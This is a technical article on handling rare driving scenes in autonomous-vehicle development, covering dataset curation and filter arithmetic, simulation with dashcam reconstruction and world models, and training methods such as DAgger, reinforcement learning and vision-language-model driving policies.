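Huang and colleagues started with more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds from logs Motional's engineers had already filtered. Gemini processed one front-camera image per second, described what the car did and why, and scored the clip. Experts checked every clip that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them as long-tail scenes. Most of the final clips are only mildly unusual, with 81.3% scoring 5 or 6 and 0.4%, about 80 clips, scoring 9 or 10.

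A confirmed scene still needs labels, and the recorded path may not be a good one because the driver may have done the wrong thing. Waymo's raters picked the moment of decision in each scene, then chose three possible paths from a computer-generated set, at least one of which had to be acceptable, and scored them from 0 to 10. In nuReasoning, Gemini drafted an explanation of what the driver did and a risk rating for the alternatives, and people corrected the drafts. Gemini was told to treat the recorded path as the truth and, if a traffic control seemed to contradict it, to interpret the scene in a way that justified the path. If a driver rolled past a STOP paddle, Gemini's draft would therefore excuse it, and the label would be right only if a reviewer noticed.

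Finally, the team divides the scenes into one set for training and others for testing. Two clips of the same road works on the same afternoon should go in the same set, or a model could score well by recognising the place. To test for combination shift, the team also has to keep some combinations out of the training set. For instance, the training set can contain scenes with a lane closure or an ambulance, while every scene with both goes into a test set. Stoler and colleagues did this with recorded traffic.

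The three datasets are less suited to that purpose. Huang and colleagues balanced their splits by scene type and difficulty, and the mix of types in KITScenes LongTail is about the same in each split. These tests therefore mostly measure how a model handles new examples of familiar types. Xu and colleagues reserved some cities for the test set, which tests how a model handles unfamiliar streets. The policy cannot learn from withheld scenes, so a developer with only six recordings of ambulances at closures may not want to withhold any.

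### How many ambulances the datasets contain

The papers do not give the number of scenes that show an emergency vehicle, a crowd or several rare factors at once, which someone building the robotaxi in the lane-closure example would want to know. Xu and colleagues chart the share of each category, but they do not count these cases separately. They also give each scene only one category, so an ambulance at a lane closure is tagged as either "construction" or "special vehicles", and nobody can find the combination by its tags.

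nuReasoning lists emergency vehicles as a separate type and shows their share only in a chart. It groups crowds with cyclists and children under "vulnerable road users". The screening model could give a clip several types, but the paper does not report how many clips have more than one. KITScenes LongTail deliberately includes combinations such as heavy rain at night, but it groups them with accidents and road closures in a "specifically selected" class, so the size of that class does not show how many combinations there are.

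A developer can avoid this problem by labelling each factor separately: the weather, the closure, who is directing traffic, and whether an emergency vehicle is present and on which side. Engineers can then search for any combination, including ones nobody had thought of when labelling began.

### Search arithmetic

Suppose an archive holds a million clips, and 100 of them show the scene that engineers want. A filter finds 90% of those 100 (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It returns 90 true clips and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged clips show the scene. A person who spends a minute on each flagged clip needs about 168 hours to check them all.

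A second filter of the same quality, applied to the flagged clips, removes most of the false ones if its mistakes are independent of the first filter's. It keeps 90% of the 90 true clips, which is 81, and 1% of the false ones, which is about 100. Checking the remaining clips then takes three hours. The second filter also loses nine true clips, in addition to the ten that the first one missed.

| | True clips kept | False clips kept | Share that is true |
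|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After one filter | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After two independent filters | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

The share of flagged clips that are true is the filter's precision. If π is the proportion of true cases in the pool, r the recall and f the rate of false alarms, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Precision depends heavily on how common true cases are in the pool. The filter with 0.9% precision here would reach 97% in a pool where 30% of the clips were true cases. So nuReasoning's precision of 81.72%, as confirmed by experts, does not show that its search was better than Waymo's, where people kept 30%. Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs, and Gemini classed only 44.3% of the candidate scenes as normal driving. Neither paper reports recall, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many rare scenes the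 searches missed.

Two filters often miss the same scenes. One might apply rules to the labels from the perception software, while the other uses a VLM to check the front-camera images. If an ambulance comes up from behind in heavy spray, the perception software may label it a truck, and the front camera does not show it until it has passed, so both filters miss the scene. People cannot correct the error afterwards because they only look at clips that a filter has flagged.

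A shared blind spot can even make the results look better. Engineers can estimate the number of true cases by running both filters over the whole archive, removing the false alarms and comparing what is left. If the filters are independent, each finds 90 cases and 81 appear in both lists, so the estimate is

90 × 90 / 81 = 100,

which is correct. If they have exactly the same blind spot, both find the same 90 cases. The estimate is then 90 × 90 / 90 = 90, and the engineers conclude that they have found everything. Shared false alarms are a problem too. If the second filter repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about 5,000 false clips remain instead of 100.

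Checking a random sample of the rejected clips fails for very rare scenes. After the first filter, the 990,000 or so rejected clips contain ten true cases, and a sample of 10,000 would have about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. Testing the filter on known cases works better. A fire department's complaints might identify 20 occasions on which a car met an ambulance at a closure. If the filter flags the recordings of only 12, its recall is probably nearer 60% than 90%. The complaints are useful because they don't depend on the car's cameras or software, though they will over-represent encounters that went badly.

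### Why a curated set cannot give a rate

Work zones make up 42.8% of the training clips in nuReasoning, but Huang and colleagues warn that their dataset does not represent everyday driving, so this figure doesn't show how often cars meet work zones. The share of a scene type in a curated set depends on how often it occurs and how likely the search is to keep it. Suppose an archive has 1,000 lane closures and 100 ambulance encounters, and the search keeps 20% of the closures and 80% of the ambulance encounters. The finished set contains 200 closures and 80 ambulance encounters, so closures are two and a half times as common as ambulance encounters, down from ten times in the archive.

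Xu and colleagues state that the kind of scene they collected occurs with a frequency of less than 0.03%. An automatic search selected 0.1% of miles, and people kept 30% of those. The true share is higher if the search missed any such scenes. If it found only half of them, the share would be about 0.06%. The figure also depends on where Waymo drives.

To estimate a rate, a developer needs the number of miles searched and the recall of the search:

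rate = cases found / (recall × miles searched).

If a search of 50 million miles finds 90 cases of a scene with a recall of 90%, the estimated frequency is one per 500,000 miles. Curated datasets normally don't include the recall or the mileage for each type of scene. Someone judging a robot's readiness can use such a dataset to learn how the robot behaves when a scene occurs, but has to get the frequency from elsewhere.

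### More driving or a search for specific failures

A developer can focus on recording and training on more driving of every kind, or on finding particular failures and collecting scenes that address them. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues for the second approach. Its case deserves attention, but the company is arguing for a tool it built.

In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye start from the observation that a network's error usually falls slowly as training data grows. Roughly, the error is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of examples and α is often no more than 0.1. To cut the error from one in a hundred to one in a million, a factor of 10⁴, a developer would need

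(10⁴)^(1/0.1) = 10⁴⁰

times as much data, which is impossible. They also object to training on average error, because a system can fail every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist with little effect on the average. They would rather minimise the error on the worst kind of scene, averaged over many variations so that one mislabelled image does not distort the result.

Mobileye's tool, Meteor, searches an archive of millions of hours of recorded driving in which a VLM has described every clip in about 120 words and scored it for properties such as visibility and rarity. Meteor examines a model's failure, proposes a cause and tests it. In one example, it proposes that the model recognises pedestrians poorly when something hides their head or legs. It then searches for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs", runs the model on the clips it finds, and accepts the explanation if the model does much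 worse on those clips than on average. The clips then go into the training data.

The figure of 10⁴⁰ depends heavily on α. It falls to 10²⁰ if α is 0.2 and to 10⁸ if α is 0.5. It also assumes that a developer keeps collecting more of the same mixture of data, and average training error is not the same as the rate of dangerous failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't measure how much Meteor improves a driving system. Their point about averages is more convincing because it doesn't depend on α.

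The method is particularly weak at handling combination shift. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Meteor does not pursue "black swan" events, meaning essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. An ambulance at a road closure in the rain may seem like such an event in an archive with two examples, though a large fleet could meet it every day. Meteor can also search only for failures it can name, and it relies on a VLM's descriptions, which may leave out the detail that mattered.

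The best argument for general data is that a developer who collects everything does not have to guess which scenes will cause trouble. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods that improve with more data and computing have tended to beat hand-designed ones. Ordinary driving data also teaches a policy when not to react. A car trained on a thousand workers with STOP paddles and few other pedestrians might stop for anyone in a yellow jacket.

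Examples of one kind of scene may also help with others. When Huang and colleagues cut work zones to 20% of their training data, a model also became worse at locating objects in scenes without work zones. The cut removed more than a quarter of the training clips, so the loss may come from having less data rather than fewer work zones. Either explanation is compatible with the case for collecting general data. Xu and colleagues found mixed results among the models that outside teams submitted to Waymo's challenge. Extra data from other sources seemed to help those built on language models but made little difference to another group. The models differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

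When engineers have traced a failure to a lack of examples, a targeted search is a better first step than general collection, which adds few relevant scenes. Recording ten more scenes of ambulances at rainy closures would take five million miles of driving on average. The 4,000-car fleet from the earlier example would cover that in a little over eight days, but its engineers would still have to find the ten scenes in the recordings. A company with 50 cars would need almost two years. A search can't find scenes that the company's cars never recorded, so the company has to get them from someone else's data, stage them on a test track or build them in simulation.

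## Building rare scenes in simulation

A crew with a test track, an ambulance and a wet day can stage the lane-closure scene a few dozen times. A simulator can run it thousands of times, varying details such as how late the siren starts and how hard it rains. It can also test the policy in closed loop, where the simulated car carries out its plan, the scene changes in response, and the policy has to deal with the result. An open-loop test only compares a proposed path with a recording, so it can't show what happens when a robotaxi moves off too early and meets the oncoming car.

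### Four ways to make a scene

| Method | What engineers control | What they have to guess | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script it | Every position, signal and moment | How real people would move, and how everything would look | Hand work on each scene |
| Edit a recorded log | Which road users to add, move or remove | How everyone else would have reacted | Behaviour models for the other road users |
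| Reconstruct a real place from video | The car's path, and objects added to the street | Whatever the camera did not record | Recording and processing each place |
| Generate it with a world model | The description, the layout and the car's movements | Most of the detail in every image | Heavy computing |

Scripting gives the most precise control. An engineer can make the paddle turn from STOP to SLOW at second 12 in every run, which is ideal for checking one particular repair. The simulator CARLA, which Gerstenecker and colleagues used for their altered routes, works this way. But scripted scenes contain only what the designer thought of.

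An edited log starts as a recording of real traffic on a real street, but the edits soon conflict with what was recorded. If engineers add an ambulance, the recorded cars won't make way for it, because there was no ambulance when their drivers passed. The simulator then has to control those cars, often with a car-following rule that keeps each car a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead but never makes it pull over for a siren.

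Reconstruction software fits a three-dimensional model to video of a real place and renders it from new viewpoints. The images are good near the camera's original path, but farther away they blur, and objects show ghosting or holes. This problem appears quickly in closed-loop tests, because a policy that does something unexpected leaves the recorded path.

A world model is a network that predicts what a car's sensors would pick up next, based on what they just picked up and what the car does. It can generate a street scene that nobody filmed, but its makers then have no recording to check the details against.

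Developers combine these methods. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes a set of tools in which one program reconstructs recorded streets, another generates variations in weather and lighting, and a third runs the closed-loop test.

### From dashcam video to a closed-loop test

Private dashcams film work zones in many cities where no robotaxi operates. But a dashcam is a single camera with poor location data, and from one camera a small cone nearby looks much like a large one further off. Dash2Sim, the system that Ghosh and colleagues built, gets round this with Google Street View:

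1. It matches the video to Street View pictures of the same street. Google publishes where it took each picture, so the match gives the car's path in metres.
2. It detects and tracks vehicles, people, cones, barrels and signs, and places them in three dimensions.
3. It puts the path and the objects on OpenStreetMap, a public map.
4. It replays the driver's own path in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded driving from four cities, and keeps the scene for closed-loop tests if the replay scores above 90 out of 100.

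On videos with known camera positions, the first step got distances right to within 0.3%. When the researchers used ordinary satellite positioning as the reference, distances came out about 60% too large. A reconstructed street can still be three to nine metres from its true position on the map, which may put the car in the wrong lane. The replay check is therefore needed, and it doesn't require anyone to inspect the scene by hand. The real driver had no accident, so if the replayed car hits something or leaves the road, the reconstruction or the map is probably wrong.

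The researchers turned 4,375 videos into 4,244 scenes from 17 US cities, a set they call ROADWork4D. Of these, 2,201 passed the check, which requires a replay of the human's driving to score above 90. The check may also remove good scenes, because nuPlan deducts points for hard braking and near misses, which are common in difficult traffic. Replays of human driving in nuPlan's own set of hard scenes score 85, which would fail. The 2,201 scenes may therefore lean towards calmer work zones. Because scenes were included only if the human driver scored above 90, these scores don't measure how much better people drive than planners.

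In the results below, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. A planner counts as leaving the permitted lanes if it drives outside the lane segments the human driver used.

| Planner | Score | Score with moving traffic removed | Collisions | Left permitted lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 18.3 | 4.3% | 18.0% |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 32.2 | 51.8% | 30.9% |
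| Pluto (learned part only) | 32.7 | 31.0 | 10.5% | 23.4% |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 53.0 | 56.4 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Pluto with safety rules | 57.5 | 62.2 | 4.7% | 17.8% |

The planners scored low for different reasons. PlanTF barely moved forward, while Diffusion Planner drove aggressively and crashed in about half the scenes. PDM-Closed was safe but can't change lanes, which a work zone often requires. When the researchers counted every mapped lane on the route as permitted, all five scores rose, and Pluto with safety rules reached 68.8. So part of the difficulty was following the temporary channel between the cones. The strict rule may be slightly unfair, since it also penalises a planner that finds another open lane.

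Removing the moving traffic changed most of the scores only slightly, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the layout of the work zone is the main difficulty. In their simulator, though, no worker directs traffic and no driver negotiates for a gap, so this test can't show how hard a real worker with a paddle would be to handle. The videos are all from daytime in good weather, and the scenes have no traffic-light states. Ghosh and colleagues say it is still an open problem whether scores on these scenes predict results on the road.

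### Road users with written instructions

Simulating a worker who directs traffic takes more than a car-following rule. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model (VLM) to control the people in a scene. Every two seconds, the VLM receives each person's written role, a text description and a picture of the surroundings, and the outcome of the person's last action. It returns a direction, a speed and sometimes an action such as picking up an object. A second model, trained on recordings of pedestrians, turns this command into a walking path.

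Drivers get broader commands, such as "change lane" or "park", and a conventional route planner carries them out. With these commands, the controlled vehicles' no-collision score was 0.905, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.507 when the language model set the controls itself.

Annotators listed about 80 kinds of scene from their own driving experience, then dropped those that were hard to simulate, especially ones that depend on appearance, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. More than 50 types remained, and the team placed them in real nuPlan streets to make over 230 scenarios. These include children running after a ball, workers moving cones, traffic police ordering cars to stop, and medics treating an injured person. None includes an ambulance trying to get past a queue.

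In one group of scenarios, a planner earns points for progress along its route, loses points for leaving the road, and scores zero if it has a collision that is its fault. PDM Hybrid, a mainly rule-based planner with a learned component, came first with 0.651 out of 1, just ahead of the purely rule-based PDM Closed at 0.644. Pluto scored 0.616, and the other five scored between 0.242 and 0.409. Diffusion Planner made the most progress but had a safety score of only 0.425.

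This agrees with the Dash2Sim results, where planners with rules also did best and Diffusion Planner also crashed often. But both tests use nuPlan, its scoring and planners trained on its data, so their results are not independent.

The people in this group of scenarios also don't react to the car being tested. To save time, Gu and colleagues generated three versions of each scene and replayed them for every planner, so a child may keep running in front of a car when a real child would have jumped back. Testing a simple planner took 1.5 hours with replayed people and 15.1 hours with a second group of scenarios, in which the language model responded live.

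The live group tests whether the planner obeys police, stays out of areas such as crash scenes, and sounds the horn only when appropriate. A plain car-following planner scored 0.353. Adding a language model to make such decisions raised the score to 0.389. A version that could also order the car to stop scored only 0.309. It intruded far less on forbidden areas, with a penalty of 0.146 instead of 0.561, but its progress fell from 0.600 to 0.395.

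Planners in this group receive a short text on what each person is doing, such as "waving to stop a car". A planner tested on the lane closure would therefore get the worker's order in words, and rain on the lens could not affect what it receives. The simulated people also make mistakes. In ten types of scene where a program could check their behaviour, they did what the scene required in 88.9% of runs. In the other runs, about one in nine, the planner faced a different scene from the one its testers intended, so someone has to find those runs before counting the results.

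### What the 2026 world models have demonstrated

Waymo announced its world model on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera and lidar data. Waymo (2026) describes three controls: the car's own movements, the layout of the road and its users, and a written description of the weather, the time of day or a whole scene. The system can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

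These demonstrations show what the simulator can produce, but Waymo gives no figure for how much they improved its cars' driving on real roads. About ten weeks after the announcement, one of its cars drove into the flood in San Antonio. This doesn't prove the simulator useless, since Waymo never claimed to have trained its cars on the flooded cul-de-sac, but the ability to simulate a flood doesn't guarantee that a car will stop for one.

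*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a network, trained on about 21,000 hours of driving, that generates camera images from a written prompt, a first image and a moving diagram of lanes and boxes. In the ambulance example, OmniDreams would draw the ambulance, but a recording or a separate traffic model would supply its path, so realistic images are little evidence that an ambulance driver would behave that way. Objects that appeared in the first image but not in the diagram caused visual errors, so NVIDIA trained a special version to handle them.

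The main requirement is computing power. With one camera, OmniDreams produces 68 images a second on one of NVIDIA's data-centre processors. With four cameras, it needs 16 processors to produce 105 images a second. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports four frames a second for seven cameras on two processors. At that rate, a minute of driving takes two and a half minutes to simulate if the policy needs ten frames a second.

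The quality of the generated video also drops over time. On 20-second runs, a standard measure of its distance from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five (lower is better). NVIDIA says quality stays decent even after minutes. The images come in blocks, and in NVIDIA's main comparison the policies could change their plans only every 533 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels about seven metres.

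NVIDIA ran four driving policies through 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with its older reconstruction-based simulator, NuRec. The policies ranked in the same order both times. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* overstates this result by presenting it as direct evidence that the world model is a faithful stand-in for the real world. The test compares one simulator with another rather than with real driving, and it counts incidents only while the car is within four metres of the recorded path, where NuRec works best. Three of the four policies are also the same model with four, two and one cameras, and almost any usable simulator should rank them in that order.

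A driving policy built from OmniDreams itself also had fewer collisions than NVIDIA's larger research policy (4.2% against 6.9%), but this gain was again measured in simulation. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that Xiaomi already tests its driving software in a generated world, and supports its claims with image-quality scores and sample videos.

### Building the ambulance scene

The right method depends on the fault. If a log shows that the robotaxi read the paddle correctly but gave the ambulance priority, the engineers need only the positions of objects, so an edited log is enough. If the car misread the paddle through spray, they need realistic images.

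Suppose a team starts from a recorded lane closure and defines what can vary. The numbers are invented, and a real team would take them from recordings and interviews with ambulance and road crews.

| Variable | Range |
|---|---|
| Siren onset | 3 to 30 seconds before the ambulance reaches the queue, or flashing lights only |
| Ambulance speed | 5 to 15 metres per second |
| Ambulance path | Past the queue and along the shared lane; stops behind the queue; turns off before it |
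| Paddle | STOP throughout; SLOW up to 20 seconds after the ambulance arrives; STOP while the worker waves the car on by hand |
| Oncoming traffic | None to four cars already in the shared lane |
| Rain | None to 30 millimetres an hour |
| Blocked view | A van or the ambulance hides the worker for up to 20 seconds |

If each of seven variables had five settings, there would be 78,125 combinations. Driving each one for a minute would take about 1,300 hours, so testers have to choose which ones to run.

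Some variables depend on others. Heavy rain should reduce tyre grip, put spray on the lenses and make the siren harder to pick up, all at once. The positions of the vehicles should determine which views are blocked. If engineers set the blocked views separately, the simulation can hide a worker when nothing is in the way.

Next they remove the impossible settings. An ambulance travelling at 15 metres per second is 450 metres away 30 seconds before it arrives, so the car can't hear the siren that early if its microphones have a range of no more than 300 metres. Nor can the ambulance drive through an oncoming car. But a worker who turns the paddle to SLOW while cars are still coming should stay in, because people make that mistake.

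Other settings are possible but can't be passed. A car moving at speed v, with reaction time t and tyre grip μ, needs a distance of

d = v·t + v² / (2μg)

to stop, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Take a car that has just set off and is moving at 5 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second. It needs 4.1 metres on a dry road (μ = 0.8) and 5.7 metres on a very slippery one (μ = 0.4). If a worker steps out from behind the ambulance five metres ahead, the car can stop in the dry but not in the wet. Engineers may be tempted to delete the wet version as unfair. At 3 metres per second, though, the car would have needed only 2.6 metres, so the fault may be that it was going too fast past a large vehicle.

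Finally, they write down what counts as a pass. The robotaxi should:

- stay out of the shared lane for as long as the worker's last order was STOP, even if something hides the worker;
- set off within five seconds once the worker has released it and the lane is clear;
- touch nothing and stay at least a metre from every person;
- delay the ambulance by no more than ten seconds longer than a careful human driver would in the same run.

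A car that never moved would satisfy the rules about staying put and keeping clear of people, so the test also needs time limits. Gu and colleagues score progress as well as safety for the same reason, because their planner that stopped too readily scored very well on penalties alone. The limits have to apply to the outcome rather than a particular path, because there may be more than one good way to let the ambulance through. Runs in which the car asks for remote assistance need to be counted separately, or a policy could pass by asking every time.

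### The simulator's assumptions about people and rain

The main objection to these simulations is that they reproduce their designers' assumptions. Suppose the designers assume that officers always hold up a hand for at least two seconds, and they program the simulated officers to do so. A car that needs a second and a half to recognise the gesture will pass every test and then miss a real officer who flicks a hand and turns away. The test is even weaker if the developer also trained the policy in the same simulator, because the policy is then tested on the same simulated officers it learned from.

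Each of the systems described above makes assumptions like these. nuPlan's reactive cars follow the centre of their lane. Gu and colleagues' pedestrians act on roles that annotators wrote from their own experience, and a language model supplies the rest. Crowds are a particular worry because people react to one another, so a small error in one person's behaviour can spread.

Waymo uses what Genie 3 learned from ordinary video to help simulate lidar, but ordinary video contains no lidar data. Simulated lidar in a flood or a wildfire is therefore probably only as good as Waymo's own recordings of such conditions, which are rare.

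One reply is that a simulator can be useful for finding faults even if it isn't accurate. When a planner drives into the closed lane in simulation, its developers can set out real cones on a test track to see if it happens there too. This is a good argument for using simulated failures, but a much weaker one for using simulated passes, which are what a developer would like to show a regulator.

Engineers can vary their assumptions in simulation, for example by having police officers signal for anywhere from half a second to five seconds. This helps with uncertainties the engineers know about, but it won't produce an officer who directs traffic with a flashlight from inside a patrol car unless somebody thought of that case or found it in a recording. Complaints from fire crews and dashcam videos from the public can supply cases the design team would not have imagined.

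Another option is to make part of the test real. Waabi's *mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of av safety* describes a real truck on a test track whose computer receives altered sensor data, so that its software responds to simulated pedestrians and to construction zones that shift instantly. The truck's brakes, tyres and computing delays are real, but the pedestrians are still simulated, so the method answers the objection only for the vehicle.

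The most direct way to test a simulator's realism is to run the same scene in simulation and on the road. Waabi recreates real scenarios in its simulator and measures how far the truck's path differs between the two. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Tech Brew that showing a match across many realistic situations basically proves there is no difference between simulation and reality. The company now gives its simulator an average realism score of 99.7%. The method is sound, but an average can hide poor results in the rare scenes that matter most. If one test in a hundred scored 80% and the rest 99.9%, the average would still be 99.7%.

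A stricter test would use real failures. Engineers would rebuild a set of incidents in the simulator, run the software version the car was using at the time, and check whether it fails in the same way. They would do the same with similar encounters that went well, because a simulator in which every car fails would also reproduce every failure. The incidents must not be ones used to build or adjust the simulator. Even a perfect result leaves uncertainty when the sample is small. A simulator that reproduces ten failures out of ten could, at the usual 95% confidence level, have a true reproduction rate as low as 74%.

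Neither NVIDIA's paper nor Waymo's announcement includes such a comparison. Waymo could make a good one using the school-bus recall, because it knows which software release introduced the fault and which one changed the priorities. In a trustworthy simulator, the faulty release should drive away from stopped school buses much more often than the releases before and after it.

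## Training a driving policy for unfamiliar scenes

The simplest way to train a policy on rare scenes, whether collected or simulated, is to add them to the existing recordings and repeat the imitation training. But recordings of good driving contain almost no examples of what to do after a mistake, and adding more of these recordings won't provide them.

### How small errors grow

Suppose the robotaxi drifts 30 centimetres towards a row of cones. The drivers in the recordings stayed clear of cones, so the network has few examples of steering back from that position. Its next output is likely to be worse and to take the car further from anything in its training, a problem researchers call compounding error.

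Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad it can get. Take a policy that makes T decisions in a row, where each step adds at most 1 to the total cost. Let ε be the probability that the policy acts differently from the demonstrator in a situation the demonstrator would have been in. In the worst case it never recovers, so an error at the first step spoils all T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most

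ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. The usual form of the bound is εT².

With an error rate of ε = 0.01 per step and T = 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, εT² is 100. The bound therefore allows all 100 steps to go wrong, so it guarantees nothing. If errors are independent and the policy never recovers from one, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error, and on average 37 of the 100 steps go wrong.

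Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in 2011, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation):

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let it drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask an expert what the right action was in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain and repeat.

Under DAgger's assumptions, the extra cost grows roughly as εT, which is 1 in the example instead of 100. Here ε is the policy's error rate in situations it gets itself into. DAgger assumes that training can make ε that low and that the expert can recover from any single mistake with little extra cost. If recovery adds a cost of up to u, the bound becomes uεT. Steering away from the cones may take a few steps, but a robotaxi that has wrongly entered the shared lane and met an oncoming car may have no quick way out. As u approaches T, the bound approaches εT².

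Letting a flawed policy make mistakes near road workers is dangerous, so DAgger suits simulation or a test car with a safety driver. Staff who free a stuck sidewalk robot can supply similar corrections. But experts can only correct the policy's actions in situations it reaches, so if no ambulance appears at a closure, the policy isn't trained to handle one there. The error rate ε of 0.01 is an average over familiar driving. If it rises to 0.2 in an unfamiliar scene, the policy has an 89% chance of making an error within the first second.

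### Shortcut learning

A network can also learn to rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it, which is called shortcut learning. In recorded queues, drivers usually set off just after the car in front does, so a network that copies the car ahead has a low training error without using the worker's paddle as a cue. At the lane closure, the worker lets three cars through and turns the paddle to STOP, but the robotaxi, fourth in line, follows the third car into the shared lane. The models that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested had learned a similar shortcut, changing lanes because of a warning sign.

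A driving policy can also rely too heavily on the car's own recent movement, because a car that has been braking for a second usually keeps braking. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which extending a car's past movement scored well on nuScenes without any camera images. Wagner and colleagues found that two of the smaller models they tested often copied the car's past path and gave it as the future path.

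Collecting more examples of ordinary queues increases the network's reliance on the shortcut, since the shortcut works in nearly all of them. The network needs examples in which the cue and the right action disagree, such as a lead car that drives on while the robotaxi has to stay. Engineers can create these by editing logs, or they can withhold the cue during training. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, removed the past path and the navigation command from the first part of their policy's training, so that the policy had to use the images. This also removed useful information about past movement, which they restored later.

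### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to give rare scenes more weight in the training error. In the earlier example of a police officer who appears in one image in 500,000, a weight of 5,000 raises that image's share of the total weight from 0.0002% to about 1%. But a wrong label on that image also counts 5,000 times, and the network may memorise the picture instead of learning what officers do. It is safer to use many varied examples with moderate weights.

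Training on rare scenes can also leave a policy worse at ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues trained a policy on nuReasoning and tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that doesn't concentrate on rare scenes. It scored 72.7 out of 100, against 82.0 for the same design trained on NAVSIM. The NAVSIM-trained policy scored 52.6 on nuReasoning, against 65.0 for a policy trained on nuReasoning with the same kind of labels. Different cameras and scoring rules may explain part of both gaps, but a developer would be wise to keep ordinary driving in the training data.

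Engineers can teach recovery by starting training examples from bad positions. They shift the recorded car half a metre sideways, render the camera view from there, and set a path back to the lane as the target. They must leave the shift out of the targets, or the network will learn to drift. This works well for steering errors but is harder to apply to errors of judgement. A robotaxi that has wrongly passed a flagger's stop paddle, for example, may need to stop, let an oncoming car by and reverse, and recordings of human driving rarely include that sequence.

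In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, a program scores the results, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. In a closed-loop simulator, the policy has to deal with the consequences of its own errors. It can also get credit for good driving that differs from the recording. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) gives this as a reason for adding a reinforcement stage, since a recorded path is only one of several acceptable ones and imitation may penalise the others. *ReCogDrive* (2025) also starts with imitation, then uses simulation-assisted reinforcement learning to refine the part of its policy that plans the path.

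Starting with imitation makes sense because an untrained policy may succeed too rarely to learn from its own attempts. It might get through the ambulance scene only once in 10,000 runs. The policy can also learn the wrong behavior from its score. If it gains points for clearing the ambulance's way and loses none for driving through cones, it will learn to drive through cones. It will also learn any mistakes in how the simulator models people.

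Explicit rules work without examples, which is a great advantage in rare scenes. A planner might discard every path that disobeys a worker's STOP order, then choose the remaining path that makes the most room for an emergency vehicle. The learned planner with safety rules also did best in the Dash2Sim tests. But a rule about STOP paddles does nothing if perception misses the paddle, and rules can conflict, as Waymo's courtesy rule did at school buses. Twenty rules form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many for a team to check one by one. I would still put orders from workers and police into rules, because the developer can inspect how the rules are ranked and correct the ranking without retraining.

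### How a vision-language model drives

A VLM-based policy first cuts each camera image into small patches and converts them into tokens, the units a language model processes. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a 448-by-280-pixel image becomes 160 tokens. Six to ten cameras would produce thousands of tokens over a few moments, too many to process in time, so NVIDIA also describes a method that compresses all the cameras' images at one moment into 288 tokens.

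The network can then write text, one token at a time. It might list the objects that matter, explain what they mean for the car and name a decision, with each part drawing on what came before. Finally it produces a path, and designs differ most at this step:

- Poutine writes the path as text. It gives five positions, one for each of the next five seconds, and a program draws a smooth curve through them.
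- Alpamayo-R1 uses a separate decoder that starts from random values and refines them in about ten steps into accelerations and curvatures. A simple model of the vehicle's motion turns these into a path the car can physically follow.
- *UniUGP* (2025), from ByteDance, produces reasoning and a path, and also generates video of what should happen next. Predicting video lets it learn from driving footage that nobody has labelled. The car can switch the video part off to save computing.

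VLMs might help in unfamiliar scenes because they learn about ambulances, roadworks and traffic laws from general text and images before they see any driving data. A policy trained only on driving may have one response to a siren and another to a worker's paddle, with no way to reconcile them. A VLM can write that the ambulance needs the lane, that the worker controls it, and that the car should get ready to move but wait for the worker. Each part of that sentence is familiar even if the combination is new, so general knowledge might help with combination shift.

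Turning the sentence into a precise movement is harder. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without further training, correctly answered 72.9% of multiple-choice questions about motion. But it gave accurate positions for objects in only 2.4% of cases, and none of its forecast paths had an average error of less than a metre. So a model with general knowledge also needs training on driving data.

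### Scoring a proposed path

Scoring a proposed path by its average distance from the recorded one penalises a car that passes an obstacle safely on the left when the recorded driver passed on the right. Among 19 entries on Waymo's benchmark WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between this distance error and human raters' judgements.

They use the rater feedback score instead, which builds on the raters' marks out of 10 (s) for three possible paths in each scene. The program compares the proposed path with each of them after three and five seconds, using

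score = s × 0.1^max(0, r − 1), where r = max(Δ_long/τ_long, Δ_lat/τ_lat).

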